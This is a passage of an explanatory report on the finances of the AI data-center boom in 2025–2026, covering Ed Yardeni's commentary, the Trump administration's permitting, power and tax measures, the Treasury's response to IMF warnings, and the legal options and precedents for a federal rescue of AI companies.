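On October 17, Yardeni doubted that tighter credit would slow investment much, but by October 26 he was putting more emphasis on the dangers. That day's note, *Is AI Useless?*, described a "potentially toxic trifecta" of high borrowing costs, uncertain returns and doubts about whether there was enough capital for everyone's plans. According to Ma, he warned that shares could fall further if the constraints on AI worsened, and that neoclouds might have to pull back.

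He still called the constraints "healthy for the durability of the AI boom", because scarce capital should go to better projects and reduce overbuilding. Three days later, in *AI Jitters Continue While Fed Pauses Hiking Rates*, Yardeni (2026) distinguished the AI boom (the investment) from the AI trade (the shares). If the two are separate, a fall in share prices can't count against his view of the boom.

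After the midterm elections, Yardeni's *GLOBAL MARKETS CALL* (2026) described the backlash against AI as "a speed bump, not a roadblock". On November 17, with Huang gone, his *The AI Trade Is Dead, Long Live The AI Trade!* (2026) said that physical, financial and political constraints had all taken effect at the same time.

Yardeni had been predicting since mid-September that the midterms would bring chances to buy. On Saturday, November 21, he said that the market had reached its low the day before. Shares soared on Monday and were still well above that low on December 1, when he wrote that economic conditions had not justified the extent of November's "AI Panic Attack". His call on the low was very good, but Monday's rally followed the news of Huang's return, so it is little evidence that his analysis of AI debt was right.

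AI shares fell again on December 4, partly because OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. The stalled revenue matters more to Yardeni's argument than Huang's departure did. Patient lenders and generous suppliers can keep a neocloud running through a few bad months, but someone eventually has to pay for the computing power. Repaying almost $11 billion in 2027 will be a harder test for CoreWeave than anything in the autumn, especially if its customers' revenue is still flat.

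## What is the Trump administration doing to speed data-center construction?

The Trump administration can make data centers cheaper and faster to build, but it can't make AI companies' customers spend more. Most of its help comes through permits, land, power policy and tax breaks. It has lent and invested far less than the sums companies have announced at the White House.

The White House set out its approach in *America's AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, 2025. The plan cites economic growth, national security and competition with China. It contrasts America's stagnant power capacity with China's fast-growing grid, and argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. The BIS described a similar race among companies. A government that believes only one country can win has little reason to slow down, even if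 it suspects that companies are overbuilding.

### Permits and federal land

On the day the plan appeared, Trump signed an executive order called *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that support them. A project can qualify if it is large enough, for example if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, or if a cabinet secretary selects it.

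The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, which can take years. The order directs agencies to identify types of data-center work that can skip detailed study. Under the order, agencies also presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger a review. Some projects can join FAST-41, a program that sets a public timetable for all of a project's federal permits.

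Faster construction can save a borrower a lot of interest. At 6.5%, the $9 billion data-center loan in the earlier example costs almost $49 million a month in interest. A one-year delay in the first rent payment would cost $585 million, more than half of what the owners invested.

But the order speeds up only federal decisions. A privately funded data center on private land often needs no federal environmental review. It needs zoning approval from a county or city, usually a state air permit for its backup generators, and a connection from a utility. The order therefore helps gas pipelines, power lines across federal land and sites with protected wetlands more than it helps a typical data center.

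The administration is offering developers federal land for data centers, which avoids some local obstacles because counties usually have less say over what is built there. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four sites for data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It had earlier set a goal of having data centers running on its land by the end of 2027. In October 2025 the Air Force offered developers about 3,100 acres at five bases. In both programs the developers pay for construction, and the government provides little beyond the land. President Biden had also offered federal sites, but with clean-power conditions that Trump removed by executive order.

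### Power, and who pays for it

Besides using emergency orders to keep old power plants open, the administration has tried to shorten the wait for a grid connection. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, for national rules on connecting very large electricity users. He wanted faster treatment for those that bring their own power or agree to switch off during shortages. In December FERC ordered PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, to write clear rules for data centers built next to power plants.

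Trump also signed orders in May 2025 to speed up nuclear power, including an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactor licenses. New reactors take years to build even with a license, so these orders will do little for data centers due to open this decade.

By early 2026 voters were angry about their electricity bills, and the administration turned to who should pay for the power data centers need. In January the White House and a group of governors urged PJM to hold a special auction in which technology companies would sign 15-year contracts to support about $15 billion of new power plants. In March Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to pay for the new power and grid upgrades their data centers need, even if they don't end up using the electricity.

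That promise would matter most in a slump. If a data center never opened, a company that kept the pledge would keep paying for the power station built to serve it, and households would not have to cover the utility's debt. But the pledge is voluntary, and it depends on the company's ability to pay. Microsoft could easily pay for a power station it didn't need, but a slump that left OpenAI not needing the power might also put it in financial trouble.

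### Tax breaks for equipment and debt

The largest direct financial help probably comes from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax law Trump signed on July 4, 2025. It permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment, including servers and chips, in the year they start using it. Under the previous law, the extra first-year deduction was due to fall to 20% of the cost in 2026 and disappear in 2027.

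If a profitable company buys $100 million of servers, deducting the whole cost at once saves it $21 million in the first year, at the federal tax rate of 21%. On the ordinary schedule, it would save $4.2 million that year and the other $16.8 million over the next five. The total is the same, but the company gets the money sooner. At a 10% annual discount rate, the earlier deduction is worth about $3.1 million, or 3% of the servers' price. On $500 billion of American purchases a year, 3% would be roughly $15 billion.

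The deduction gives little immediate benefit to a company with no taxable profit, which has no tax bill to reduce. It therefore helps Microsoft and Alphabet much more than a loss-making neocloud.

Another provision matters more to companies with a lot of debt. Federal law limits the interest a large company can deduct to 30% of a measure of its profit. From 2022 to 2024, companies had to subtract depreciation, the yearly loss of value on their equipment, from that profit before calculating the limit. The new law lets them calculate the limit without subtracting depreciation.

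For example, a company that earns $1 billion before $700 million of depreciation and $280 million of interest has a profit of $20 million. Under the stricter rule it could deduct only $90 million of interest, so it would owe about $44 million in tax, more than twice its profit. Under the new rule it can deduct all the interest and owes about $4 million. Data-center owners have a lot of depreciation, so the change makes borrowing cheaper for them, and debt is the part of the boom that worries the IMF most.

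### Public money and private promises

The permitting order directed the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support qualifying projects, possibly with loans, loan guarantees, grants or purchase agreements. The money has to come from programs that Congress has funded, because an order of this kind doesn't provide any. The government's investments and loans have gone mainly to chipmaking and electricity.

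| Project | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in Intel, August 2025 | $8.9 billion | US government |
| American Electric Power's transmission lines, October 2025 | $1.6 billion | Private loan that the US government guarantees |
| Restart of a Three Mile Island reactor, November 2025 | $1 billion | US government loan |
| Southern Company's power plants and grid, February 2026 | $26.5 billion | US government loans |
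| Gas power plant in Ohio, February 2026 | $33 billion | Planned, mostly with Japanese state financing |
| Stargate, January 2025 | Up to $500 billion | Planned private investment |

The first four items come to $38 billion, less than 8% of the figure announced for Stargate, and none of them pays for a data center. The government bought about a tenth of Intel with grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. Taxpayers will share in any gains but are also exposed to a fall in chip stocks.

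The energy loans make borrowing cheaper for utilities. If Southern pays one percentage point less than it would to private lenders, it saves up to $265 million a year. Loans to regulated utilities are fairly safe because the utilities can usually recover their costs from customers, but households could then pay for power plants built for data centers that never open. The Three Mile Island loan is protected instead by Microsoft's agreement to buy the reactor's electricity for 20 years.

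Japan's money comes from a trade deal in which Japan promised to finance $550 billion of American projects, with Trump making the final selection. Stargate involves even less government control. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced it beside Trump the day after his inauguration and planned to raise the money themselves. His endorsement may still have helped them raise money if lenders took it as a sign that the government wanted the project to succeed.

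### The Treasury's reply to the IMF

A week before the October meetings in Bangkok, IMF head Georgieva warned in Singapore that disappointing AI earnings could become "a far-reaching shock" (Kurtenbach, *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt*, 2026).

CFi.CN reports that unnamed US Treasury officials thought the IMF was too pessimistic. They pointed to record American share prices and strong output. They argued that the administration's policies on tax, trade, energy and deregulation would bring more investment, higher productivity and lasting growth, and that AI could be a positive shock to the economy.

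The Treasury officials who spoke on the record that week made different points. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent submitted a written statement to the meetings on October 14. Newsroom America's *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) summarizes it in detail and mentions neither AI nor excessive pessimism. Bessent promoted Trump's policies on investment, energy and regulation, and wanted the IMF to pay more attention to trade imbalances. He also welcomed its move toward "more risk-based financial sector surveillance", which fairly describes the work behind the AI warning.

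The next day Bessent's counselor David Zervos told CNBC that people should remember "how messy their forecasts have been in the past". International Business Times' *The IMF Called on the U.S. to Reduce Spending. Washington Pushed Back* (2026) shows that he was answering criticism of American government debt, not the AI warning. Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF chief urges the US and other wealthy nations to rein in debt* that Georgieva had said growth alone could not fix a debt of more than $40 trillion quickly enough. Zervos is right about the forecasts, but the IMF has sometimes been too optimistic, as it was in April 2008.

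Record share prices are a weak answer to a warning that shares may be too expensive, and by then the Nasdaq had already fallen from its peak. The productivity argument is better, because faster growth would help AI companies earn the revenue they need. But the IMF itself expected steady US growth, supported by consumer spending and AI investment, according to IANS's *IMF sees US growth at 2.3 pc through 2027* (2026). The Treasury was mostly disputing how much weight to give to bad outcomes.

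On October 17 the IMF's steering committee, which includes the United States, issued a statement acknowledging that "advanced intelligence technologies" had lifted investment and trade but also carried risks (The Straits Times, *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks*, 2026). The committee's chair, Saudi Finance Minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan, who issued the statement on its behalf, emphasized that all members had agreed to it and said there was "no room for complacency" (Shalal, Lawder and Strupczewski, *IMFC chair says global economy resilient; delegates walk out on Russian official*, 2026). Washington therefore accepted a mild version of the warning, though statements that need agreement among nearly 200 countries are usually mild.

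### What is slowing construction?

Residents object to data centers' noise, water use and demand for power, and they can often stop a project that federal officials support. Data Center Watch, run by the security firm 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, up from $64 billion over roughly the previous ten months. The totals include projects that were only postponed and some that might never have found financing anyway.

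Electricity bills have given the opposition wider appeal. PJM holds auctions to ensure that enough power plants will be available in future years. The price in most of its region rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $333 for 2027–28. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centers. Household bills rose by a much smaller percentage because this charge is only one part of them. Still, in November 2025 Democrats who campaigned on power bills won two seats on Georgia's utility commission by wide margins.

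Congress can't easily undo Trump's measures, even after the Democrats' gains in the 2026 midterms, because repealing the tax law would take his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. It could refuse to fund new loans or investments. State legislatures, utility commissions and county boards can do more to slow construction, since they control taxes, electricity rates and land use. UBS's estimate that political opposition puts 30% of capacity at risk is therefore plausible, even with a president who wants to build.

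An election won't increase the supply of transformers, the equipment that changes the voltage of electricity. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in 2025 that buyers were waiting about 128 weeks for large ones. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated that the construction industry needed 349,000 extra workers in 2026.

Some of the administration's other policies make these shortages worse. In 2025 it put 50% tariffs on steel, aluminum and many copper products, which data centers and power lines use heavily. Its immigration raids have removed construction workers and made others afraid to come to work. The 2025 tax law ends tax credits for most wind and solar projects that begin construction after July 4, 2026. The government's Energy Information Administration expected solar farms and batteries to provide 81% of the generating capacity added in 2025, and they are usually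 quicker to build than gas plants.

### Does promotion make a sudden halt less likely?

Removing obstacles should prevent some failures, because a developer whose data center opens on time starts collecting rent before its cash runs out. Political obstacles can also frighten investors, as they did after the midterms. A president who supports data centers makes that less likely, at least for projects that depend on federal decisions.

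But permits would not have helped with the autumn's other troubles, such as high interest rates, CoreWeave's debt and OpenAI's stalled revenue. Georgieva said in Singapore that the building boom was contributing to inflation, so faster construction may even keep rates high.

Government help also increases the possible losses. Suppose shortages would have limited developers to 60 data centers, but government help lets them build 80. If customers need 90, the extra 20 will probably make money. If customers need only 50, the number of empty data centers triples from 10 to 30, even though construction rose by only a third. More empty buildings would also push down rents at the full ones, so even careful owners would lose money.

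Britain's railway boom is some evidence that easy approval can feed an investment mania. In 1846 Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new lines, and companies never built roughly a third of them. Parliament did not cause the boom by itself, because investors were already eager to buy railway shares. Trump's policies are not the sole cause of the AI boom either, since the hyperscalers were rapidly increasing their spending before he returned to office and are also building in countries where his policies don't apply.

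The administration's measures probably reduce the risk that permit problems or power shortages will halt construction, but also make a halt caused by weak revenue more expensive. Weak revenue looked like the more serious danger in December 2026. A large data center that receives its permits in 2026 may not open until 2028 or later, and its owners will need customers then, whether or not OpenAI's revenue has started growing again.

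## Would the US government rescue AI companies?

If an AI slump stopped lending across the economy, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury would probably step in, as they did in 2008, 2020 and 2023. A rescue of OpenAI or CoreWeave is much less likely. The White House ruled out a federal bailout in 2025, and a large one would probably need new money from Congress.

### What officials and companies have said

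On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", as quoted in Tangermann's *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. According to Storyboard18, she said a federal guarantee could lower borrowing costs and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's price that lenders will finance. For example, a company buying $10 billion of chips might borrow $9 billion instead of $7 billion, and so put in $1 billion of its own money instead of $3 billion.

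Friar soon backed down, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". Wheeler (2025), in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, quotes her revised position that building industrial capacity "requires the private sector and government playing their part".

On November 6, 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". If one company failed, he said, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the same day that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", according to Tom's Hardware. The next day, unnamed officials confirmed that the administration had no plans for a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

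But OpenAI had made written requests for other kinds of help. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2025), listed them in a letter to the White House that month. OpenAI wanted Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. It also wanted loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for expanding industries that the military needs. Altman said the only guarantees OpenAI had discussed were for chip factories. The requests were for help with growth, not a rescue, but Warren suspected that OpenAI was trying to become so entangled with the economy that the government would have no choice but to save it.

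The White House did not reply to that letter, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). In January 2026, Warren asked Altman when OpenAI would seek a bailout. OpenAI had by then committed to spend nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years.

Trump seemed more interested in owning part of the AI companies. In June he said that a public partnership in them "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). When TIME asked whether the government could take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied, "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Buying shares in a healthy company is not a rescue, but a government that owned a tenth of OpenAI would lose money if OpenAI failed, which would make later help more tempting.

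During the autumn sell-off, senior officials mostly argued that the industry was sound. Treasury Secretary Bessent told a private investor conference, "I don't see a systemic problem", according to Hedgeweek's *Bessent dismisses systemic AI risks at private hedge fund investor gathering*. He pointed to the leading companies' profits and their founders' large personal stakes. Technology shares were still falling when he spoke. Meta's plunged that week after the company spent more cash than its business generated, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*.

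On October 28 an interviewer asked Bessent about AI debt with double-digit yields. He said the Treasury was monitoring it and that neoclouds were only a small part of the industry, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, came closer to Yardeni's view. According to a report in early November by the Chinese technology site TMTPost, he said well-funded companies holding shares and debt across the industry might step in if a borrower got into trouble, though he didn't expect them to need to.

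Neither man offered public money in these remarks. If neoclouds are as unimportant as Bessent suggested, the government has little reason to save one. Bessent had also refused AI developers a "liability shield" in September, but *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) makes clear that he meant protection from legal responsibility for harm done by AI, not from unpaid debts.

On October 28, House Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled a nonbinding resolution against AI bailouts that calls for failing companies to enter bankruptcy (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). The idea also has some appeal on the right. *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (Bolt, 2026) urged Republicans to embrace it.

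Besides refusing to save OpenAI, the draft text from Casar (2026) would deny extra funds or "exceptional regulatory support" to financial institutions facing collapse because of AI, and would instead help the Americans those institutions harmed. Refusing to rescue banks is much riskier than refusing to rescue OpenAI, because a bank's failure can cut off credit to people and companies that never invested in AI.

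### What Huang's return revealed

Trump's intervention at Nvidia in November showed how readily he might act. His allies had argued that Jensen Huang was "too big to fail" for the US economy, and Trump called into a board meeting to press for Huang's return (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt (2026), in *Too big to fail*). Trump said the directors were much easier to convince after the sell-off worsened (Reklaitis (2026), in *Trump’s push to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

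*Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that Trump has long treated the stock market as the final measure of his leadership. He also feared that a Chinese company might hire Huang. Trump's own Nvidia holdings were worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, though the White House says outside institutions manage them without his involvement.

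The headline of Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) called the episode the first government bailout of the AI industry. Senator Bernie Sanders responded that the owners of big technology companies, not taxpayers, should bail out any AI companies that fail. No public money changed hands, so "bailout" overstates what happened. But unlike the officials of 2008, Trump acted while ordinary borrowers could still get loans, and shareholders benefited most. A president who reacts to share prices may step in much earlier, if he can find a legal way.

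### What the law allows

Under the Constitution, the government can spend only money that Congress has provided. Existing laws offer six main ways to help.

| Form of help | Who must approve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve emergency loans | Normally at least five Fed governors, and the Treasury secretary | Broad programs only, for solvent borrowers |
| The Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund | Treasury secretary and president | A modest fund, meant mainly for currency markets |
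| Energy Department loans | Energy secretary | Energy projects likely to repay |
| Defense Production Act | President or an official he delegates | Production essential to national defense, within funds from Congress |
| Buying shares | The agency with the money | No general legal power to do it |
| Purchase contracts | The agency buying the service | A real need, and money in its budget |

The Fed makes emergency loans under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. It used this power to save AIG in 2008, but the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ended such loans to single companies. Under the Fed's rules, a program must now have at least five eligible borrowers and support a market or sector of the financial system, and it can't be designed to help particular companies avoid bankruptcy. A program for five struggling neoclouds would have enough borrowers but would probably still break the rules.

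A program to support the whole corporate bond market would be easier to defend. In 2020 the Fed bought about $14 billion of corporate bonds and bond funds. Most of the bonds came from companies that had been investment grade before the pandemic, so Oracle could qualify for a similar program at its current rating, but CoreWeave couldn't. Credit spreads began to fall when the Fed announced the program, weeks before it bought anything, so a similar announcement could help Oracle even if the Fed bought none of its bonds. Congress later barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to back a copy of that program, so the Fed would need either very good collateral or another source of protection against losses.

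Treasury secretaries have used the Exchange Stabilization Fund creatively. It backed a guarantee of money market funds in 2008 and Fed loans to banks in 2023, and Bessent used it to provide $20 billion to Argentina in 2025. But its net assets are about $40 billion, less than CoreWeave's debt and leases. The $700 billion program that paid for many of the 2008 rescues has been closed to new investments since 2010.

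Energy Department loans can pay for power plants and grid equipment, but not for OpenAI's computing bills. A 1990 law also requires agencies to have money from Congress to cover the expected losses on their loans, which makes lending to weak borrowers much more expensive than lending to sound ones. Officials would need $1 billion to lend utilities $50 billion if they expected to lose 2% of it, but $30 billion to lend the same amount to failing companies if they expected to lose 60%.

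The Defense Production Act lets the government make loans, guarantee loans and make purchases. The president must normally find that the country needs the product for its defense and that private industry won't supply it in time, but he can waive some conditions in an emergency. Trump could plausibly say that AI computing qualifies. Money is the tighter limit, since the 2025 tax law gave the act's fund $1 billion. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress keeps renewing them.

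The Trump administration took its stake in Intel using grants meant for chipmaking, which an AI developer could not normally receive. The Fed could not easily take a stake instead. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that it had exceeded its powers by demanding shares in AIG in return for its loan, although an appeals court later threw out the case because the shareholder who sued had no right to bring it. However, the administration has boldly taken advantage of other companies' need for federal help or approval, which one expert calls "chaotic state capitalism" in Osmonbekov (2026), *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*.

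Purchase contracts are the least controversial form of help, but agencies usually have to let companies compete for them. In June 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. To replace a tenth of OpenAI's current revenue, the government would have to buy about $5 billion of services a year, 25 times the maximum value of that contract.

Congress could remove any of these limits by passing a new law, and in a panic it can move fast. On September 29, 2008, the House rejected the $700 billion rescue program. The S&P 500 fell almost 9% that day, and four days later the House passed an amended version. The resolution from Casar and Waters is even easier to abandon, because it would not bind anyone even if it passed, and it expires with the current Congress in January 2027 unless somebody reintroduces it.

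### Rescuing lenders without rescuing the developer

Protecting the financial system would usually cost much less than keeping an AI developer in business. Suppose a developer can't pay for $60 billion of computing power it has promised to buy. The cloud companies absorb $45 billion of the loss from their profits. Their weaker suppliers can't repay $15 billion of loans, of which banks hold $5 billion.

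The government would have to provide $60 billion to prevent all these losses by rescuing the developer, and three-quarters of that would protect cloud companies that could afford the loss. It might only need to replace the banks' $5 billion of lost capital to keep them lending. The Fed could also lend to solvent banks against good collateral through the discount window, its regular lending program, without using emergency powers.

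The remaining $10 billion of bad loans is harder to deal with. Private credit funds and insurers hold much of the AI debt, and they have no regular access to the discount window. The Fed could lend to them only through a broad emergency program, and it would have to decide which were solvent while nobody knew what their loans were worth. Rescuing banks would therefore be straightforward, but rescuing other lenders would be much less so. The government has a good reason to help the funds if they stop lending to healthy companies, but not merely because their investors lost money.

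### The carmakers and the telecom companies

The rescue of General Motors and Chrysler is the best precedent for saving companies that are not banks. In December 2008 the Senate blocked a bill to lend the carmakers $14 billion. President George W. Bush then lent them $17.4 billion from the bank rescue program, even though Congress had created it for financial institutions. That program no longer exists, so a president could not use it to bypass Congress again.

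President Obama's administration forced out GM's chief executive and put GM and Chrysler through bankruptcy in 2009. The government spent about $80 billion on rescuing the car industry and got about $70 billion back. The rescue saved the businesses and many of the jobs, but GM's old shareholders lost nearly everything, including any who had bought shares in the hope of a rescue. GM's bondholders, who were owed about $27 billion, received a tenth of the new company and the right to buy more shares.

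Telecom companies got no such help after the crash of 2000. WorldCom carried a large share of the internet's traffic. In July 2002, after an accounting fraud, it filed what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history, but its network kept running. The company emerged from bankruptcy in 2004 as MCI, with most of its debt gone, and Verizon later bought it.

Global Crossing had spent billions of dollars on undersea fiber-optic cables before it went bankrupt, and a Singaporean company then bought most of the company for $250 million. A Hong Kong partner had withdrawn from the deal after American officials raised security concerns, so the government influenced who owned the cables without paying for them.

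Lawmakers did support some rescues in those years. A law enacted eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, offered airlines $5 billion in aid and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. Helping an industry hurt by terrorists is easier to justify than helping one that has built too much. AI companies would look more like the telecom companies in this respect, unless a war or some other outside event caused the slump.

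The two precedents also differ in whether private lenders would lend enough. A company restructuring in bankruptcy needs new loans to pay its workers and suppliers. In 2002 WorldCom arranged up to $2 billion from banks. In 2009 GM couldn't raise enough from private lenders, so the US government lent it about $30 billion. Without that money, GM might have had to close factories that could have become profitable again.

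In December 2026 CoreWeave was still raising billions from private investors, so a bankrupt neocloud could probably have found a lender or a buyer. The case for public loans would be much stronger if credit froze. Even then, a bankrupt AI developer would have less political support than GM, which employed about 90,000 Americans and supported dealers and suppliers across the country.

### Do lenders already expect a rescue?

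Critics worry that AI companies are borrowing cheaply because lenders expect the government to rescue the companies. This moral hazard could lead companies to build too much even if no rescue comes.

Lenders can charge less if they expect a rescue. Let *d* be the yearly chance that a borrower defaults, *L* the share of the loan that lenders lose in a default without a rescue, and *p* the chance that a rescue repays them in full. To break even, lenders must charge a spread of *d* × *L* × (1 − *p*). With *d* at 4% and *L* at 50%, the spread is 2% if they expect no rescue and 1.5% if they think a rescue has a one-in-four chance. On $10 billion of debt, that difference would save the borrower $50 million a year.

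A low spread alone doesn't prove that lenders expect a rescue, because a borrower with a 3% chance of default and no hope of one would also pay 1.5%. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare AI companies with equally risky borrowers that nobody would rescue. They could also compare a company's bonds with its shares, because a rescue like those of 2008 protects creditors much better than shareholders. If the share price suggests a high risk of failure but the bonds trade as if they were safe, lenders may be counting on a government rescue.

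Market reactions to sudden news about a rescue are another way to test whether lenders expected one. Friar mentioned a backstop on November 5, 2025, and Sacks ruled out a bailout the next day. If lenders had been counting on help, yields on AI companies' bonds should have risen more than yields on similar bonds after his statement. Tangermann's article describes investors as alarmed by Sacks, but a fall in AI shares that week would be weak evidence, because investors had other worries and a rescue might not have helped shareholders.

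The problem has occurred before, with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government did not officially guarantee their debt, but investors assumed it would protect them, and in 2001 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that this assumption lowered the companies' borrowing costs by about 0.4 percentage points. The government did protect bondholders when it took over both companies in 2008. Later evidence on big banks is more mixed. The Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that they had borrowed more cheaply than smaller banks during the financial crisis, but that the advantage had since shrunk or perhaps reversed.

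The neoclouds show little sign of such an advantage. Lenders who expected a rescue of CoreWeave would not have demanded a yield of about 15% in October. The hyperscalers borrow cheaply, but their profits are enough to explain it. Friar's argument is evidence against a large hidden subsidy at OpenAI. She said guarantees could "really drop the cost of the financing", according to Stocktwits' *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*. If lenders already treated OpenAI's debt as nearly guaranteed, a formal guarantee would have saved it very little.

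Opponents of a bailout want to rule it out before lenders start to expect one. On the morning of the November 20 sell-off, the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asked Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstances. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, wants policymakers to prepare now for the industry's demands. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, think Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing to help the industry's leaders.

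A refusal to rescue AI companies reduces moral hazard only if lenders believe it, and the House's reversal on the bank bailout in 2008 gives them reason to doubt it. A more credible plan would include ways to keep banks lending and to pay for an orderly bankruptcy, because politicians are more likely to let a company fail if they think they can contain the damage.

Some critics also count indirect help as a bailout. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) argues that a bipartisan bill is full of favors for the AI industry. Easier permits can make a data center more valuable and so reduce its lenders' losses, but they don't repay anyone if the building has no tenant.

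### National security

The best case for rescuing an AI developer is that the United States might otherwise lose ground to China. If several American developers ran out of money during a credit freeze, their research teams could scatter in weeks and take years to rebuild, while China's government might keep its own companies going through the slump. Friar implied that Washington already saw AI as a strategic asset, according to Storyboard18. Trump's fear of losing Huang to China suggests he would be open to this argument.

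Sacks answers that other companies would take over if one failed. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, similarly rejects the comparison with banks and calls failure one of Silicon Valley's key characteristics. Bankruptcy doesn't destroy data centers, and researchers can move to other American companies. The government can also block a foreign buyer on security grounds, at little cost. A rescue would punish rivals that had borrowed more carefully and couldn't stop the best researchers from leaving.

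This answer is weaker if every developer is in trouble at once, because there might be nobody to take over. But Google can pay for AI research from its advertising profits, and Microsoft from its software business, so American AI development would probably continue even if OpenAI and Anthropic both failed. If the military depended on a particular model, the government could pay to keep that model running without taking on the developer's other debts. Nvidia is probably the American company that would be hardest to replace, but its huge profits make it unlikely to need a rescue.
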